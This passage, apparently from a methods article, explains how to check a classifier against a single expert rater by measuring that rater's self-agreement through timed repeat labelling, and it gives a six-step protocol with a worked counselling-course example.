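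The test needs at least three human labels per item and usually about 100 items. Omar and colleagues recommend using it only if human agreement is at least 0.2, because a model that answers at random can pass when people barely agree. The test also can't detect errors that the model shares with the human raters.

That last limitation would be severe if the three human labels for each item all came from one expert labelling it three times. The calculation doesn't depend on who gave each label, so it would still produce a result, and a classifier could pass by reproducing that expert's habits. Passing would support using the classifier in place of another round of labelling by that expert, but not in place of experts in general.

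### A minimal protocol for one rater

A study that can afford only one rater can still measure that rater's random error. The following steps would add about a third to the expert's work on the 400 recordings:

1. **Before labelling:** Write rules for the borderline cases that are easy to foresee. Hide the classifier's predictions and any self-ratings from the rater.
2. **Choosing repeats:** Select at least 100 items at random, or all of them if there are fewer. Even 100 repeats leave a margin of error of about 7.5 points at a self-agreement of 82%. For a rare category, sample flagged and unflagged items separately and weight the results by how common each group is.
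3. **Timing:** Repeat the items two to four weeks after the first pass, in a new order and without showing the first labels. This is a compromise between memory and changing standards, and very memorable items may need longer.
4. **Disputed items:** Have the rater label the items with conflicting labels twice more, mixed with some others. With about 18 disputed recordings, this gives only a rough indication of whether the rater had lapses or was flipping coins.
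5. **Scoring:** Keep the first labels as the reference labels. Correcting only the repeated items would leave an answer key with different amounts of noise in different places. If the rater has time to repeat every item, use the majority after a third label on the disputed ones.
6. **Reporting:** Publish the full table of first and second labels, the interval between passes and the way the repeats were chosen. Give self-agreement with its confidence interval, kappa and the range for the ceiling. Put the measured score before any corrected one.

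For the counselling course, the organisers could report that the classifier matched 78% of the expert's marks, and that the expert gave the same mark 82 times out of 100 when marking again three weeks later. This puts the ceiling between 82% and 90%, or between 74% and 95% after allowing for the small retest. They should add that no second expert marked the recordings, so nobody has checked the expert's usual labels.
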